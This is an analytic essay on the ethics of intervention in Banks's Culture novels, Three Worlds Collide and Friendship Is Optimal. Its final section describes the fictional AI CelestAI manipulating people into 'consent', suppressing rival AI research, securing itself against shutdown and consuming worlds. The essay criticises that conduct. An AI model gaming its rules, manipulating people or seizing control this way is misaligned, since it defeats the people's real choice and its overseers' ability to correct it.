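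When the man Sma knows as Zakalwe finally reaches Livueta, she tells Sma that he is Elethiomel. The real Zakalwe was her long-dead brother. Elethiomel grew up with them and later fought against them in a civil war. He killed Livueta's sister, made a chair from her bones and sent it to Zakalwe, who then killed himself. Elethiomel's guilt may explain why he works so hard for the good side, but it is frightening that Sma trusted him with the fate of whole societies without knowing who he was.

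Earlier in his career, he asks Sma how she knows that Special Circumstances is on the right side. She replies, in an exchange reproduced in The New Atlantis, that "we even think we can prove it, but we can never be sure". She says the usual rules of right and wrong break down in her work, as physical laws do in a black hole. He says that might sound like a good excuse for bad behaviour. She admits that it may be only an excuse, but says her people at least need one, while many others don't. Sma claims less for Special Circumstances than Banks did.

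The Culture's war with the Idirans was an open conflict, but it shows how high casualties can get. Banks's appendix to *Consider Phlebas* puts them at 851 billion, including machines, with a margin of error of 0.3%. The war also destroyed 53 planets and major moons and damaged six stars. The margin of error alone is about 2.6 billion, which may be comparable to the number of Chelgrians who died in their civil war.

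Banks may have meant the figure's precision as a joke about official histories. The figure covers only the losses from the fighting. To decide whether the war was worth fighting, the Culture would also need to know how many people the Idirans would have killed or enslaved if nobody had resisted them.

### Leaving Earth alone

In "The State of the Art", the Culture uses Earth as a control, a similar case left untreated to estimate what would have happened without intervention. The crew of the ship that visits in 1977 disagree about what to do. Sma, who tells the story, says she wanted "maximum interference", because she couldn't bear to keep humans safe from the Culture while they devoured themselves. Arnott quotes this passage at the head of his essay *Iain Banks & The Culture*. One of Sma's colleagues recommends destroying the planet. The ship decides to leave Earth alone and watch whether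 its people escape from barbarism or destroy themselves.

Another member of the crew, Linter, wants to stay on Earth permanently and gives up his drug glands and other modifications. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, explains that Linter considers Earth's people more natural because they live as they have to, while people in the Culture live as they want to. Sma replies that humans are no more natural than she is, just as an amoeba is no more natural than a human "just because it's cruder". Linter later dies after a street attack in New York. He is sincere, but unlike most people on Earth, he chose the hardships he admires.

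Earth alone makes a poor control, because one planet can't show what usually happens to societies that get no help. The Culture would need many similar planets and would have to choose at random which ones to help. Otherwise, it might help the most promising societies and then take credit for progress they would have made anyway.

Using controls also means that the Culture must abandon some people it could save. More than ten million children under five died on Earth every year in the late 1970s, many from diseases that the ship could presumably have cured. But if the Culture helped everyone, it would have nothing to compare its results with, and so it couldn't provide the proof that Banks demands.

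### How a small error reverses the answer

Banks gives no formula, but his argument is about expected results. Let q be the chance that an intervention fails:

expected balance = (1 − q) × benefit if it succeeds − q × harm if it fails

The benefit and harm of an intervention are both measured against what would happen if the Culture did nothing. Suppose a successful intervention would improve 1,000 lives, each by an amount worth one tenth of a life saved. The benefit would equal 100 lives saved. If the same intervention failed, it would start a war that kills 900 people.

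| Chance of failure | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 15% | 85 | 135 | −50 |

Suppose an intervention by Contact would save 100 lives if it succeeded and lose 900 if it failed. If Contact estimates the risk of failure at 5%, it will expect to save 50 lives on average. If the risk is really 15%, the intervention will lose 50 lives on average, even though it has an 85% chance of success.

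The answer also depends on how Contact values an improved life. If each improvement is worth only a twentieth of a life, the benefit falls to 50, and the balance at a 5% risk is 47.5 − 45, or 2.5. Better forecasting can't settle how much an improvement is worth, because that is a question about values, and the people whose lives are at stake might answer it differently from Contact.

Contact will also tend to pick the cases where it is too optimistic. Imagine ten societies in which the true risk of failure is 10%, so that interfering does no good on average. Contact estimates the risk at 5% for five of them and 15% for the other five. It sensibly interferes only in the first five, expecting to save 250 lives in total, but the true expected gain is zero.

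Banks would reply that experience corrects such errors, and with enough experience it can. But 20 interventions may not be enough. If each had a 15% risk of failure, there would still be about an 18% chance that no more than one failed, and Contact could then mistake the risk for 5%. The Culture has had thousands of years and a galaxy full of societies to learn from, so it could build up a much longer record than any government on Earth. Banks's appeal to statistics is therefore more reasonable for the Culture than it would be for us. Still, a record is useful only if the cases are alike, and Contact may learn very little about the Chelgrians from the fall of Azad.

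None of this shows that the Culture should never intervene. Where a government is already killing people on a vast scale, the benefit of stopping it is much larger, so a plan can still be worthwhile even if Contact makes a bigger error. If success in the example would save 900 lives, the plan would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%. Relying on this calculation is most dangerous when a society is unjust but fairly stable, as the Chelgrians' seems to have been.

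### Defence or satire?

When Roberts asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, Banks answered "Probably too much". Some critics agree that the novels broadly defend intervention, but disagree about what kind of politics that serves.

Chris Brown's essay "'Special Circumstances': Intervention by a Liberal Utopia" (2001) distinguishes the Culture from the modern West, but argues that it represents the best of what the West might become without scarcity. In his later piece, Brown compares its interventions with the Responsibility to Protect. This principle, which members of the United Nations endorsed in 2005, holds that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities, and that any use of force should go through the Security Council. The comparison fits Azad's cruelty quite well, but Special Circumstances doesn't have to persuade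 any equivalent of the Security Council. Brown also observes that the Culture's agents are practically invulnerable among less advanced peoples. This removes another restraint, since a government that sends soldiers abroad usually has to justify their deaths to its voters.

Arnott defends intervention from the left. He considers *Star Trek*'s rule against interference a product of liberal relativism and calls the Culture "utterly bolshevik", because it tries to shorten the time that societies spend under feudalism, capitalism or tyranny. He admits that characters in the novels always lose something by doing good. Jacobs thinks the closest real equivalent is George W. Bush's foreign policy, and calls the Culture "neoconservatism on the greatest imaginable scale". Banks opposed the invasion of Iraq so strongly that he cut up his passport and posted it to Downing Street. Jacobs sees no contradiction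 between that protest and the novels, because Bush lacked a Mind's abilities. But this defence depends on the Minds being better forecasters, and the Chelgrian war is a reason to doubt that they are.

Other critics think the stories undermine the Culture's claims. *The Dialectic of Decadence and Utopia in Iain M. Banks's Culture Novels* (Mendlesohn, 2005) describes the Culture as essentially decadent. If that is right, the Culture may need people to rescue more than they need its help. Damnjanović finds a similar idea in the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who suggested that poor and violent countries might be healthy for liberal democracies because they absorb the energies of restless citizens, though he added that whether this is good for the poor countries is another question. Damnjanović also cites the critic Paul Kincaid, who thinks Banks's utopia exists only for those who live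 inside it.

Horová calls the operation against Azad an unethical game in which the end justifies the means. She quotes Gurgeh's thought during the final match that "the Culture had become the Empire, the Empire the barbarians". David Farnell reads the novel as a story about pre-emptive regime change and is more forgiving. He thinks the Culture's struggle to survive among other civilisations forces it to violate its own principles. But Azad was far away and much weaker than the Culture, so survival is a poor excuse for the operation.

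Two readings of the game fall between these camps. Gualeni argues in *Fictional Games* that presenting power as a game reminds readers that even the worst regime could change. Labuschagne, in *Deconstructing Utopia in Science Fiction*, thinks the novel's irony lets Banks keep the utopian hope of a perfect ending while undermining it.

The choice of narrator is good evidence that the novel treats intervention ironically. Everything readers know about Azad comes from Flere-Imsaho, the agent who blackmailed Gurgeh, threatened the emperor and perhaps killed him. The drone admits to making up some details and finishes by asking, "Would I lie to you?" Readers who take the novel as proof that intervention works are relying on the agent's own account of its success.

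The Culture also denies outsiders its citizens' right to a say in decisions that affect them. The people of an Orbital could vote on a cable car, but nobody asked the Chelgrians whether they wanted to risk a civil war to get rid of their castes. Banks never suggests that Contact secretly consults any of the people it hopes to free, though it could do so even in a tyranny, where a referendum would almost certainly warn the tyrant.

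## Three Worlds Collide: happiness imposed by a stronger species

In *Three Worlds Collide*, humans are the ones who receive help from a stronger civilisation. Unlike Special Circumstances, this civilisation tells them exactly what it plans to do and why. It would like them to agree, though it can proceed without their agreement.

Yudkowsky posted the novella in eight parts in early 2009. The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, describes a future in which AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology only "sort-of" did. Humans still live for centuries and travel between stars through wormholes called starlines. The aliens who want to help them evolved naturally and then redesigned themselves to be happy. The story is therefore about engineered happiness, and its troubles don't come from a badly programmed computer.

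### The Babyeaters

A human ship from the colony of Huygens investigates a nova, a violent flare-up of a star. The nova has disturbed every starline connected to that star, so it attracts other explorers too. The first are crystalline aliens with weaker technology than the humans, and they have left their shields down.

The human commander, Akon, has to decide whether to raise his own shields. He sees the meeting as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they do worse than if both had cooperated. He leaves his shields down, and the ships exchange libraries.

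The humans then read that the aliens eat their children. A parent may have a hundred, all able to think and talk, but only one survives. The custom began when early tribes kept their young in shared pens and couldn't feed them all. Tribes that ate most of their young raised stronger survivors, and these tribes punished any parent who tried to spare a child. The aliens' feelings about honour and friendship grew out of this custom, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". They could now redesign themselves to have only one child each, but they choose not to.

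A child's brain keeps working in its parent's stomach for about a month, probably in great pain. Each year the adults eat about ten times their own number of children, so at any moment about five children are dying for every six adults (10 × 1/12).

The pilot wants to destroy the alien ship and come back with an army. Akon refuses, because the Babyeaters haven't fired even though they can guess how humans see them. The ship's Confessor, an official who guards the crew's sanity and isn't allowed to command, objects that the pilot hasn't thought his crusade through. The rescued children would grow up wanting to eat their own children. The crew could exterminate the adults, imprison them forever or alter the species' genes, but the ship's expert on aliens thinks altered Babyeaters would hate themselves.

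Meanwhile, the Babyeaters send a long, careful argument for eating children. They say, for example, that it speeds up evolution and so helps a species survive. This persuades nobody on the human ship. Humans don't care about fast evolution for its own sake, and neither do the Babyeaters, who were eating children long before they had heard of evolution.

### What the Superhappies offer

A third ship arrives, crewed by a species whose name for itself translates as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People. A single system in their bodies seems to carry both genes and thoughts, so they communicate by having sex and feel what others feel. They have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. The news about the Babyeaters' children upsets them so much that only three officers, who specialise in emergencies, can still work.

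One of these officers, the Lady 3rd, tells Akon that human suffering hurts her people too and asks him to end it. He says humans chose to keep it. She replies that human children didn't, and that a child in pain doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to stop. Akon has no good answer, because he has just told her that he can respect the Babyeaters' choices but not what they do to children who never made that choice.

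She then proposes that all three species change their values until they can live together.

| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who become conscious only after the hunt, though they may still flee and scream by instinct |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of whom they eat shortly before consciousness; a Superhappy experience meant to deepen love |
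| Superhappies | Their preference for simple pleasures, if total pleasure doesn't fall much | The same infant-eating; more complex pleasures, a sense of humour and art that humans enjoy |

Akon finds this unbelievably civilised. He admits that the Superhappies are offering humans more than humans had planned to offer the Babyeaters. The method is attractive because the species can live together without first proving whose values are correct.

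But the exchange is lopsided. The science fiction writer Peter Watts recommended the story in a blog post, *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), and his readers argued about it. One of them paraphrased the terms as "We will force you to eat your children and like it", in return for some art and jokes. The same reader asked why a species that can learn to eat infants couldn't learn to tolerate a little human pain, and how long the Superhappies would stay super happy if they blended their values with those of every species they met.

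The Lady 3rd partly answers the question about tolerating pain. She says that if her people met a species they couldn't repair, they would stop sharing its pain and feel only an urge to relieve it. Her people could therefore stop their own hurting without changing humans. A commenter under *The Super Happy People*, the story's third part, noticed that she avoids altering her own people's sympathy because altering others is simpler, and that Akon could have said much the same about human pain.

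### An offer backed by force

Akon's crew estimate that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans and are about 200 years ahead in technology. Their ship absorbs debris from the nova and grows by 2% an hour, so it could double every 35 hours. At that rate, one ship would become nearly 800 in two weeks if the debris lasted. Humans can't outrun such a fleet or hide the starline that leads home.

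In an ordinary bargain, each side compares the offer with what it would have if it refused. If the humans refuse, the Superhappies will follow them and change them anyway, so the humans' agreement would be very weak evidence that the terms are good.

Before Akon gives his answer, the ship's engineer reveals a way to resist. According to the Babyeaters' library, an ordinary starship drive can make a star explode. Human physicists had evidently known this and hidden it. Destroying a star also destroys its starlines, so the crew could blow up the star where the three species met, or go home and blow up the star at Huygens.

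| Choice | Are humans changed? | Can the Superhappies rescue the Babyeaters' children? | Human deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the star where the ships met | No | No | The crew |
| Accept the compromise | Yes | Yes | An unknown number of suicides |
| Destroy the star at Huygens | No | Yes | About 15 billion |

At first the crew consider only the star where the ships met, and they are delighted, because only they would die. Then Akon reminds them of the Babyeaters' children, who would keep dying forever. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept.

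After the Babyeaters refuse the compromise, the Superhappies destroy their ship. The Lady 3rd explains that more children would die if there were any delay in conquering the Babyeaters. She is right, but a strong power could use the same argument to act without consent in almost any emergency.

### The two endings

After Akon accepts, the pilot lunges at him and the Confessor draws a stun gun. Yudkowsky wrote two versions of what happens next.

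In "Normal Ending: Last Tears", the Confessor stuns the pilot and the agreement stands. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn its terms. Many people on Earth do the same, and some parents kill their children too. The government won't publish the number of deaths and hides the bodies from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop them. When the alien ships come, Akon is terrified but steps into a capsule that will take him to be changed. The last line is "And he lived happily ever after."

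In "True Ending: Sacrificial Fire", the Confessor stuns Akon, breaks his oath and takes command. The ship returns to Huygens and starts to blow up its star. This takes three hours and 41 minutes, which isn't long enough to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. Fifteen billion people die, by the crew's reckoning, and many ships full of children leave a moment too late. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

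The labels come from visual novels, a kind of interactive fiction that often has several endings. Yudkowsky told his readers that the second ending would become the true one only if somebody thought of it before he posted the first, and somebody did. "True" therefore means that it happened in the story, not necessarily that the crew chose well. But Yudkowsky made his own view fairly clear when he told commenters that the Superhappies were as nice as aliens could be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values".

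Yudkowsky doesn't make the second ending comfortable. In the epilogue, while the crew wait nine minutes for the blast to reach them, the Confessor observes that people can kill billions by pressing a button if they believe it is right. The engineer, whose home planet is being destroyed, is in agony but turns down an offer to be stunned because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right."

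Some readers thought the humans had behaved worse than the aliens, because the Superhappies cooperated as fairly as they knew how and the humans broke their word. Another reader replied that a prisoner's dilemma exists only if both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, and humans who prefer a dead colony to the compromise don't meet that condition. The reply is correct as game theory, but it doesn't lessen the harm to the people of Huygens, the colony in question.

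### What fifteen billion deaths buy

A rough sum shows what a reader has to believe to prefer each ending. Let N be the number of humans alive, all of whom the Superhappies would change. Let D be the number who die at Huygens, and let v be the fraction of what makes a life good that the change would remove. Accepting costs the equivalent of v × N lives, and refusing costs D lives. The two are equal when

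v = D ÷ N

The story gives D as 15 billion but never gives N, which matters a great deal.

| Human population | Loss per person at which refusing breaks even |
|---|---|
| 30 billion | 50% |
| 150 billion | 10% |
| 1.5 trillion | 1% |
| 15 trillion | 0.1% |

A reader who thinks life without pain, embarrassment or heartbreak would be 10% worse should refuse the change if there are more than 150 billion humans and accept it if there are fewer. Someone who thinks the change would replace each person with somebody else should treat it as death and refuse if there are more than 15 billion. Someone who thinks it would improve life should accept it whatever the population.

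The suicides complicate this, because if a quarter of humanity followed the crew's example, acceptance would kill 15 billion of 60 billion people, as many as refusal would, even if the change itself were harmless. Akon expects the proportion on Earth to be higher. But the Superhappies might have been able to calm people's fears if the humans had told the Superhappies what was happening.

The same sum casts doubt on the crew's hurry. The president of Huygens asks for nine hours, because eight would be enough to evacuate the whole planet. Her own Confessor stuns her. Waiting would save nearly everyone unless the Superhappies arrived first, so it is the better bet if

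chance that they arrive × v × N < D

If each of 1.5 trillion people would lose 10%, the crew should wait unless the chance of the Superhappies arriving during the wait is above 10%. The Lady 3rd said her people would deal with the Babyeaters first, which would take weeks. But in the Normal Ending a Superhappy ship reaches human space soon after the crew get home, so the danger was real.

The formula also leaves out the way to refuse that would have killed the fewest humans. Destroying the star where the ships met would have protected humanity and killed only one crew. The 15 billion therefore die so that the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters' children. Even a billion adult Babyeaters would eat 15 billion children in 18 months, so someone who values those children as much as human ones may find the sacrifice reasonable. One reader preferred to abandon the alien children, and pointed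 out that people already buy ice cream with money that could feed starving children. A reader who prefers the True Ending has to think that the change to humans and the death of the alien children would each be worse than the loss of Huygens.

Some people dispute that small losses add up in this way. If a trillion people each lose 2% of what makes life good, the total is equal to 20 billion deaths by this method, but no individual has lost anything like a life. A commenter suggested that the badness of doing the same wrong to more and more people may approach a limit. If so, a larger population wouldn't always strengthen the case for refusing. Adding up losses also leaves out the difference between letting aliens change people and killing people who never agreed to die.

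It is also unclear whose values should decide the size of v. Akon expects that the people who accept the change will later bitterly regret the suicides, and also regret not having eaten the dead infants' bodies. People who saw the change as a loss beforehand would come to see it as an improvement. The Superhappies could truthfully promise that everyone would be glad in the end, but the same would be true of almost any change if they also rewrote people's standards.

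### Many goods instead of one

Yudkowsky thinks a sincere attempt to make people happy can go so wrong because human values are complicated. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of his essays, describes his complaint about people who try to compress morality into "One Great Moral Principle" and want to program it into a superintelligence. He says people want many different things for their own sake, and that leaving even one of them out of an AI's goal could be catastrophic.

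An optimiser that cared only about pleasure, for example, would deceive people about everything, or sacrifice friendship, surprise or independence, if this made them slightly happier. Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays describe some of the goods he thinks such an optimiser would neglect.

The Superhappies are much better than this. They value peace, and they value truth so highly that they don't lie. But they have no strong attachment to making their own choices or to remaining the people they are. When Akon protests that humans chose to keep pain, the Lady 3rd replies that her people care less about that choice than his do. She is sincere, and she offers generous compensation in everything she knows how to value.

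Yudkowsky's view is convincing as a description of what people want, but a long list of human values doesn't show that pain belongs on it, or how much pain anyone should accept for the sake of the rest. When the Confessor asks Akon whether he would like a life full of sex and without pain or sorrow, Akon can only say "Not... really". The Confessor treats this answer as enough because it is Akon's own judgment. That seems a weak basis for a decision about billions of children, who might judge differently.

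All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a fan-written wiki, tries to explain why so many readers preferred the Normal Ending. It reads the story as an attack on wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure circuits. People find wireheading pathetic because a wirehead has no use for friends and doesn't make or discover anything. But the Superhappies have friends, build better ships than we do and crossed space to meet strangers. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. All The Tropes objects that the story's choice is between Socrates dissatisfied and "Archimedes satisfied", which makes dissatisfaction hard to defend.

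This is the best argument for the Normal Ending, and the terms of the compromise strengthen it because humans wouldn't become Superhappies. Akon expects that people would still have art, stories and love, and would be less than human, but "not all that much less".

One answer is that nobody knows what else would disappear along with pain. The commenter who noticed the Lady 3rd's double standard thought humans should resist because they can't remove pain without disturbing other things they value, and the Superhappies clearly don't understand humans well enough to do it for them. The Superhappies had assumed that human childbirth was a pleasure. This is a good reason to begin with volunteers and wait a few decades, but a weaker one to refuse for ever. The Superhappies might have agreed to wait if Akon had asked for time.

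Humans in the story also change their own values. Akon's society has legalised rape, and the Confessor says that people who remembered old Earth nearly tried to overthrow the government because of it. Most present-day readers would find this far more horrible than a life without embarrassment. Human values would change even without the Superhappies, so if the crew are right to save humanity from them, part of the reason must be that humans should be the ones to change their values, even when they change them badly.

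### Are the Superhappies right about suffering?

The Confessor tells Akon that the aliens' opinions aren't evidence of what is right, because the aliens aren't asking the same question. On this view, when humans say "right" they refer to the things humans care about, and the Babyeaters' word for "good" refers to something else. The two species can agree on every fact and still want different things. This is what Yudkowsky means by naturalistic metaethics. It explains why the Babyeaters' long argument fails, but it is harder to apply to the Superhappies, who appeal to things that humans do care about.

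A commenter under *The Super Happy People* objected that Superhappy values may strike us as a better expression of our own, whereas ours don't strike the Babyeaters that way. Another commenter thought the two cases were more alike than they look, because Babyeaters also dislike suffering but rank avoiding it below their duty to eat children, just as humans rank it below their right to run their own lives. Each ranking seems obvious to those who hold it. If that is so, humans have to defend their own ranking and can't dismiss the Superhappies just for having a different code.

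Several readers saw no good defence. One asked, "Aren't they right?" and wondered why anyone would keep children suffering. This reader added that if children needed pain to learn and develop, the Superhappies should be open to that argument, since they also value learning. Another proposed that the Superhappies should invite every human infant to leave home and join them. He expected all the infants to accept and thought this would be their rational choice.

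The reply was that infants can't consent to such things, and that children rarely want to leave their parents. A child who screams during a vaccination wants the needle to stop, and parents are right to overrule the child. Babyeater parents would claim the same right. But most vaccinated children live long enough to judge the decision for themselves, while 99 in every 100 Babyeater children die before they can.

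Outside fiction, the best-known advocate of abolishing suffering is the British philosopher David Pearce. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using genetic engineering and other technology to remove suffering from all sentient life, including wild animals. The Superhappies never mention animals, as a commenter complained, although a species that can't bear a child's broken finger should also be horrified by what wild animals suffer every day.

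Another commenter raised the usual objection that pain protects us, since people who can't feel it don't notice when they injure themselves. Pearce answers that pain could be replaced with "gradients of bliss", so that people would still feel better or worse but would never feel bad. Someone who touched a hot stove would feel much less wonderful than a moment earlier and pull their hand away. He also argues that raising a person's general level of happiness need not change what that person loves or believes.

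This might work for toothache, if the drop in pleasure were sharp enough to get someone's attention. It is harder to apply to grief, because a widower who feels only slightly less blissful after his wife's death may have lost part of what it meant to love her. Yudkowsky's point about many different goods seems much stronger here. The Superhappies treat bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles as a single problem, but a person could gladly give up bodily pain and still want to keep romantic troubles.

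People also disagree about how bad ordinary human suffering is. In the discussion on Watts's blog, one reader thought the Babyeaters were simply wrong, while the Superhappies were overreacting to mild pain. Someone replied that "mild" depends on what you are used to. Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for a starving man but misery for Bill Gates. To a species that has never had a headache, a human childhood may look like torture. The first reader answered that what counts is how the suffering feels to the sufferer, and that a fair judge would have to understand every side's experience from within. The Superhappies communicate by sharing experience, so they may one day be able to do this. But they decide to change humanity within hours of meeting it, before they have felt what a human life is like.

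Pearce's programme could begin with people who want it, which would avoid most of what makes the Superhappies frightening. The Lady 3rd would object that the children of everyone who refused would go on suffering. Courts in many countries already accept part of her argument. They will overrule parents who refuse a child a life-saving blood transfusion, but not parents who let a child suffer embarrassment or heartbreak.

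## Friendship Is Optimal: an AI with an almost right goal

The Superhappies would change humanity whether or not humans agreed. The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* can't do that, because its programmer has forbidden it to alter people's minds or move them into a computer without their consent. It keeps this rule to the end of the story, by which time nearly everyone has consented and the AI has turned the Earth into computer hardware.

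The AI was built to run a game in which it plays Princess Celestia, the ruler of the pony kingdom of Equestria, so readers call it CelestAI.

### From a game to the galaxies

The toy company Hasbro wants an online game based on its cartoon and hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make it. Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading AI researchers. An earlier game of hers used an AI called Loki, which the studio shut down when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. Hanna believes that somebody else will soon make something as dangerous, and she wants a safe AI to exist first. TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan guide to the story, criticises her judgement, arguing that she was rich enough to build any AI she thought necessary and didn't have to tie it to ponies.

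*Equestria Online* opens in 2011. CelestAI controls every pony that isn't a player, improvises their conversation, and learns what each player responds to. It awards badges and points, which are useful only because people like to see a number go up. A lonely student called David makes friends with Butterscotch, a shy pony controlled by CelestAI.

CelestAI then invents a way to copy a human brain into the game. The process destroys the body, so nobody can come back. Many of the early emigrants are terminally ill and have little to lose. CelestAI persuades David by appealing to his loneliness, telling him that attractive women at college only want "bad boys", which may or may not be true.

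As more people leave, life gets worse for those who stay. Workers with essential but unrewarding jobs have good reason to emigrate, and Lars, who has made a fortune from the game, finds less and less to spend it on. To protect its position, CelestAI deletes Hanna's research from every website it can find and persuades programmers who might build a rival to emigrate. It also destroys another programmer's AI, which was about to release a plague that would fix every human face in a smile.

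The last man on Earth never agrees. CelestAI lets him die and then converts the planet, including all its remaining plants and animals, into computers that run Equestria. Its probes can't travel faster than light, but over hundreds of millions of years CelestAI consumes the Milky Way and starts on other galaxies.

Bukal, who read a draft on LessWrong, warned Iceman that ordinary readers would wonder why nobody tries to switch CelestAI off. Bukal's own answer was that a superintelligence would make sure it was invincible before doing anything likely to upset people. Bukal also asked what CelestAI would do when it ran out of matter. Its goal gives it no reason to stop before then, because more hardware always lets it satisfy people a little more, or for a little longer.

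### What the goal permits

The goal and its limits can be written as a constrained maximisation, which means getting as much as possible of one thing without breaking certain rules:

choose the plan with the highest total, over all humans, of: expected satisfaction of that person's values through friendship and ponies

subject to: nobody is altered or uploaded without saying yes, and CelestAI coerces nobody into uploading

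CelestAI always prefers a higher total, but it only has to meet each rule. A driver who is late for a train but obeys a speed limit of 70 will drive at exactly 70, and will look for a road with a higher limit. Similarly, CelestAI follows Hanna's exact definitions and looks for the way to meet each rule that lowers the total least.

| Part of the goal | What Hanna presumably wanted | What it also permits |
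|---|---|---|
| "Satisfy values" | Happy players | Serving selfish values as readily as kind ones |
| "Through friendship and ponies" | A game that suits the cartoon | Turning everyone into a pony |
| "Human" | An AI that cares about people | Destroying anything outside the definition |
| Consent | Free choice | A yes from someone drunk or desperate |
| No coercion | No threats | Arranging events so that refusal becomes unbearable |

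CelestAI doesn't judge anyone's values. It builds each emigrant a separate region of Equestria, called a shard, and fills it with ponies designed to suit that person. David's shard has about 20 females for every male, and Lars's has nearly 100. Lars spends most of his time there drinking and having sex. The designed ponies are conscious and content, but CelestAI made them because somebody else would enjoy their company.

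To add people's satisfactions together, CelestAI has to measure everything on one scale. It shows the results to emigrants as points, and David notices that an intellectual breakthrough has earned him four times as many as a particularly good night of sex. He wonders whether the breakthrough made him four times as happy. A person might value both without thinking that any number of such nights would make up for never understanding anything.

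The designed ponies also make the total harder to interpret. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has confirmed that CelestAI values them as much as humans. Suppose a piece of hardware can run either one former human with a score of 100 or ten simpler ponies with a score of 50 each. The ponies would score 500 together, so an AI that maximised the total would run them and leave the human waiting. CelestAI doesn't do this in the story, so its real goal must contain something more, perhaps a rule that new ponies are worth making only if they please somebody who already exists.

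The clause about ponies does serious damage. Hasbro wanted to sell toys, and its branding became a permanent rule for the human race. CelestAI compromises where it can. For example, ponies don't eat meat, so it grows plants that taste like meat. But uploading always changes the mind somewhat, so that people can walk on four legs and find other ponies attractive. CelestAI therefore satisfies the values of someone slightly different from the person who agreed to upload.

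One LessWrong reader thought the ponies helped the story because they are strange enough to seem like someone else's fantasy. That seems right, because if CelestAI had offered beaches and good restaurants, fewer readers would have noticed that it was imposing anything.

### Why a yes is not enough

Lars distrusts CelestAI and is hard to persuade. At one of the centres where people can try out Equestria, he gets drunk on a single virtual beer. The story suggests that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol into his blood. He agrees to emigrate, and the agreement counts because Hanna's definition requires the speaker to say certain words, but not to be sober or understand them.

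He then spends a miserable month as a pony before he asks CelestAI to alter his mind so that he will enjoy it. Afterwards he complains that it should have arranged for him to want this sooner. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it used the miserable month to make him want the change. Bukal liked how the story keeps showing that people probably leave even a casual conversation with a superintelligence in whatever state of mind it wanted.

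A better definition could exclude obvious abuses such as alcohol. The harder problem is that CelestAI controls the circumstances in which people decide. Suppose a baker called Ruth likes her town, and CelestAI scores her present life at 60 and her life as a pony at 100. If it asks her to emigrate today, there is a 10% chance that she will agree. If it first persuades her friends and customers to emigrate, her life in the empty town will score only 20, and the chance that she agrees will rise to 90%.

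| Plan | Chance of yes | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask today | 10% | 100 | 60 | 64 |
| Empty the town, then ask | 90% | 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Upload her without asking | Not needed | 100 | Not applicable | 100, but forbidden |

The rule forbids the last plan, so CelestAI empties the town. Having to get Ruth's consent lowers its score by only eight points, and the rule protects her very little. She has lost the life she wanted whatever she answers, and if she refuses, she has to live alone in an empty town. An AI with no consent rule would at least have had no reason to empty the town first.

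Nobody in this example has lied to Ruth or threatened her, and each of her neighbours said yes too. CelestAI may not need a plan for each town, because each person who emigrates leaves the outside world a little emptier and the next person easier to persuade. A doctor who leaves may be making a sensible choice for herself, but her patients have to find another doctor.

CelestAI can also ask again. Ruth can change her mind at any time after refusing, but never after agreeing. If she has a 20% chance of giving in each time she is asked, she has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of refusing ten times in a row.

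One fix is to make the rule stricter. *Friendship is Optimal*, a commentary from the online forum of a science fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, says that setting's benevolent superintelligence would also willingly satisfy people's values through ponies, but with "rather tighter consent rules" and some ethical constraints. Hanna could have required people to be sober, well informed and free to take a year to decide, which would have helped Lars. But Ruth could meet all these conditions and still say yes, because her town would be just as empty after a year.

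Hanna could instead have forbidden CelestAI to influence the circumstances of the choice. But CelestAI runs a game with a vast number of players, so almost everything it does influences those circumstances. To enforce the rule, somebody would have to work out how Ruth's life would have gone if CelestAI had never existed.

Hanna could instead have removed the reward for getting a yes. If a refusal also scored 100, whatever happened to Ruth afterwards, both permitted plans would score 100 and CelestAI would gain nothing by emptying the town. But it would also gain nothing by saving her bakery from a fire, because her life outside Equestria would no longer affect the score. This might be acceptable if other people were looking after the town and CelestAI stayed out of it, but it is a poor design for an AI that is supposed to help everyone.

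Yudkowsky had already described a similar failure in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the future matches whatever its owner has specified. For safety it has a Regret Button, and any future in which the owner presses it gets an enormous negative score. In one case a burning beam crushes the owner before they can press the button, so that future still scores very well.

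Both the button and the consent rule use a simple signal to represent something more complicated that people care about. This works only while the machine can't affect the signal, as a thermometer works until someone holds a match to it. A LessWrong reader once suggested wishing for a future in which you would never regret the wish. Another replied that a genie could grant this by removing your capacity for regret, and someone else thought it would be easier to kill you.

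### Who counts as human

CelestAI counts a being as human if its brain is organised enough like a human brain. In a distant galaxy it finds a species with six limbs that most people would never call human. The species fits the definition, so CelestAI persuades its members to upload as well. It kills other intelligent species that don't fit the definition when it takes their planets apart for material.

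This is because the formula's total includes only humans, so a planet with ten billion other thinking beings adds nothing to it. If CelestAI turns the planet into computers, former humans can live longer or think faster. The consent rule doesn't protect the other beings, since it applies only to humans.

A broader definition of "human" would save more species, but they would still have to become ponies. CelestAI kills civilisations that fall outside the definition and endlessly tries to persuade the rest. The only people it leaves alone are the last man on Earth and any others who refuse until they die.

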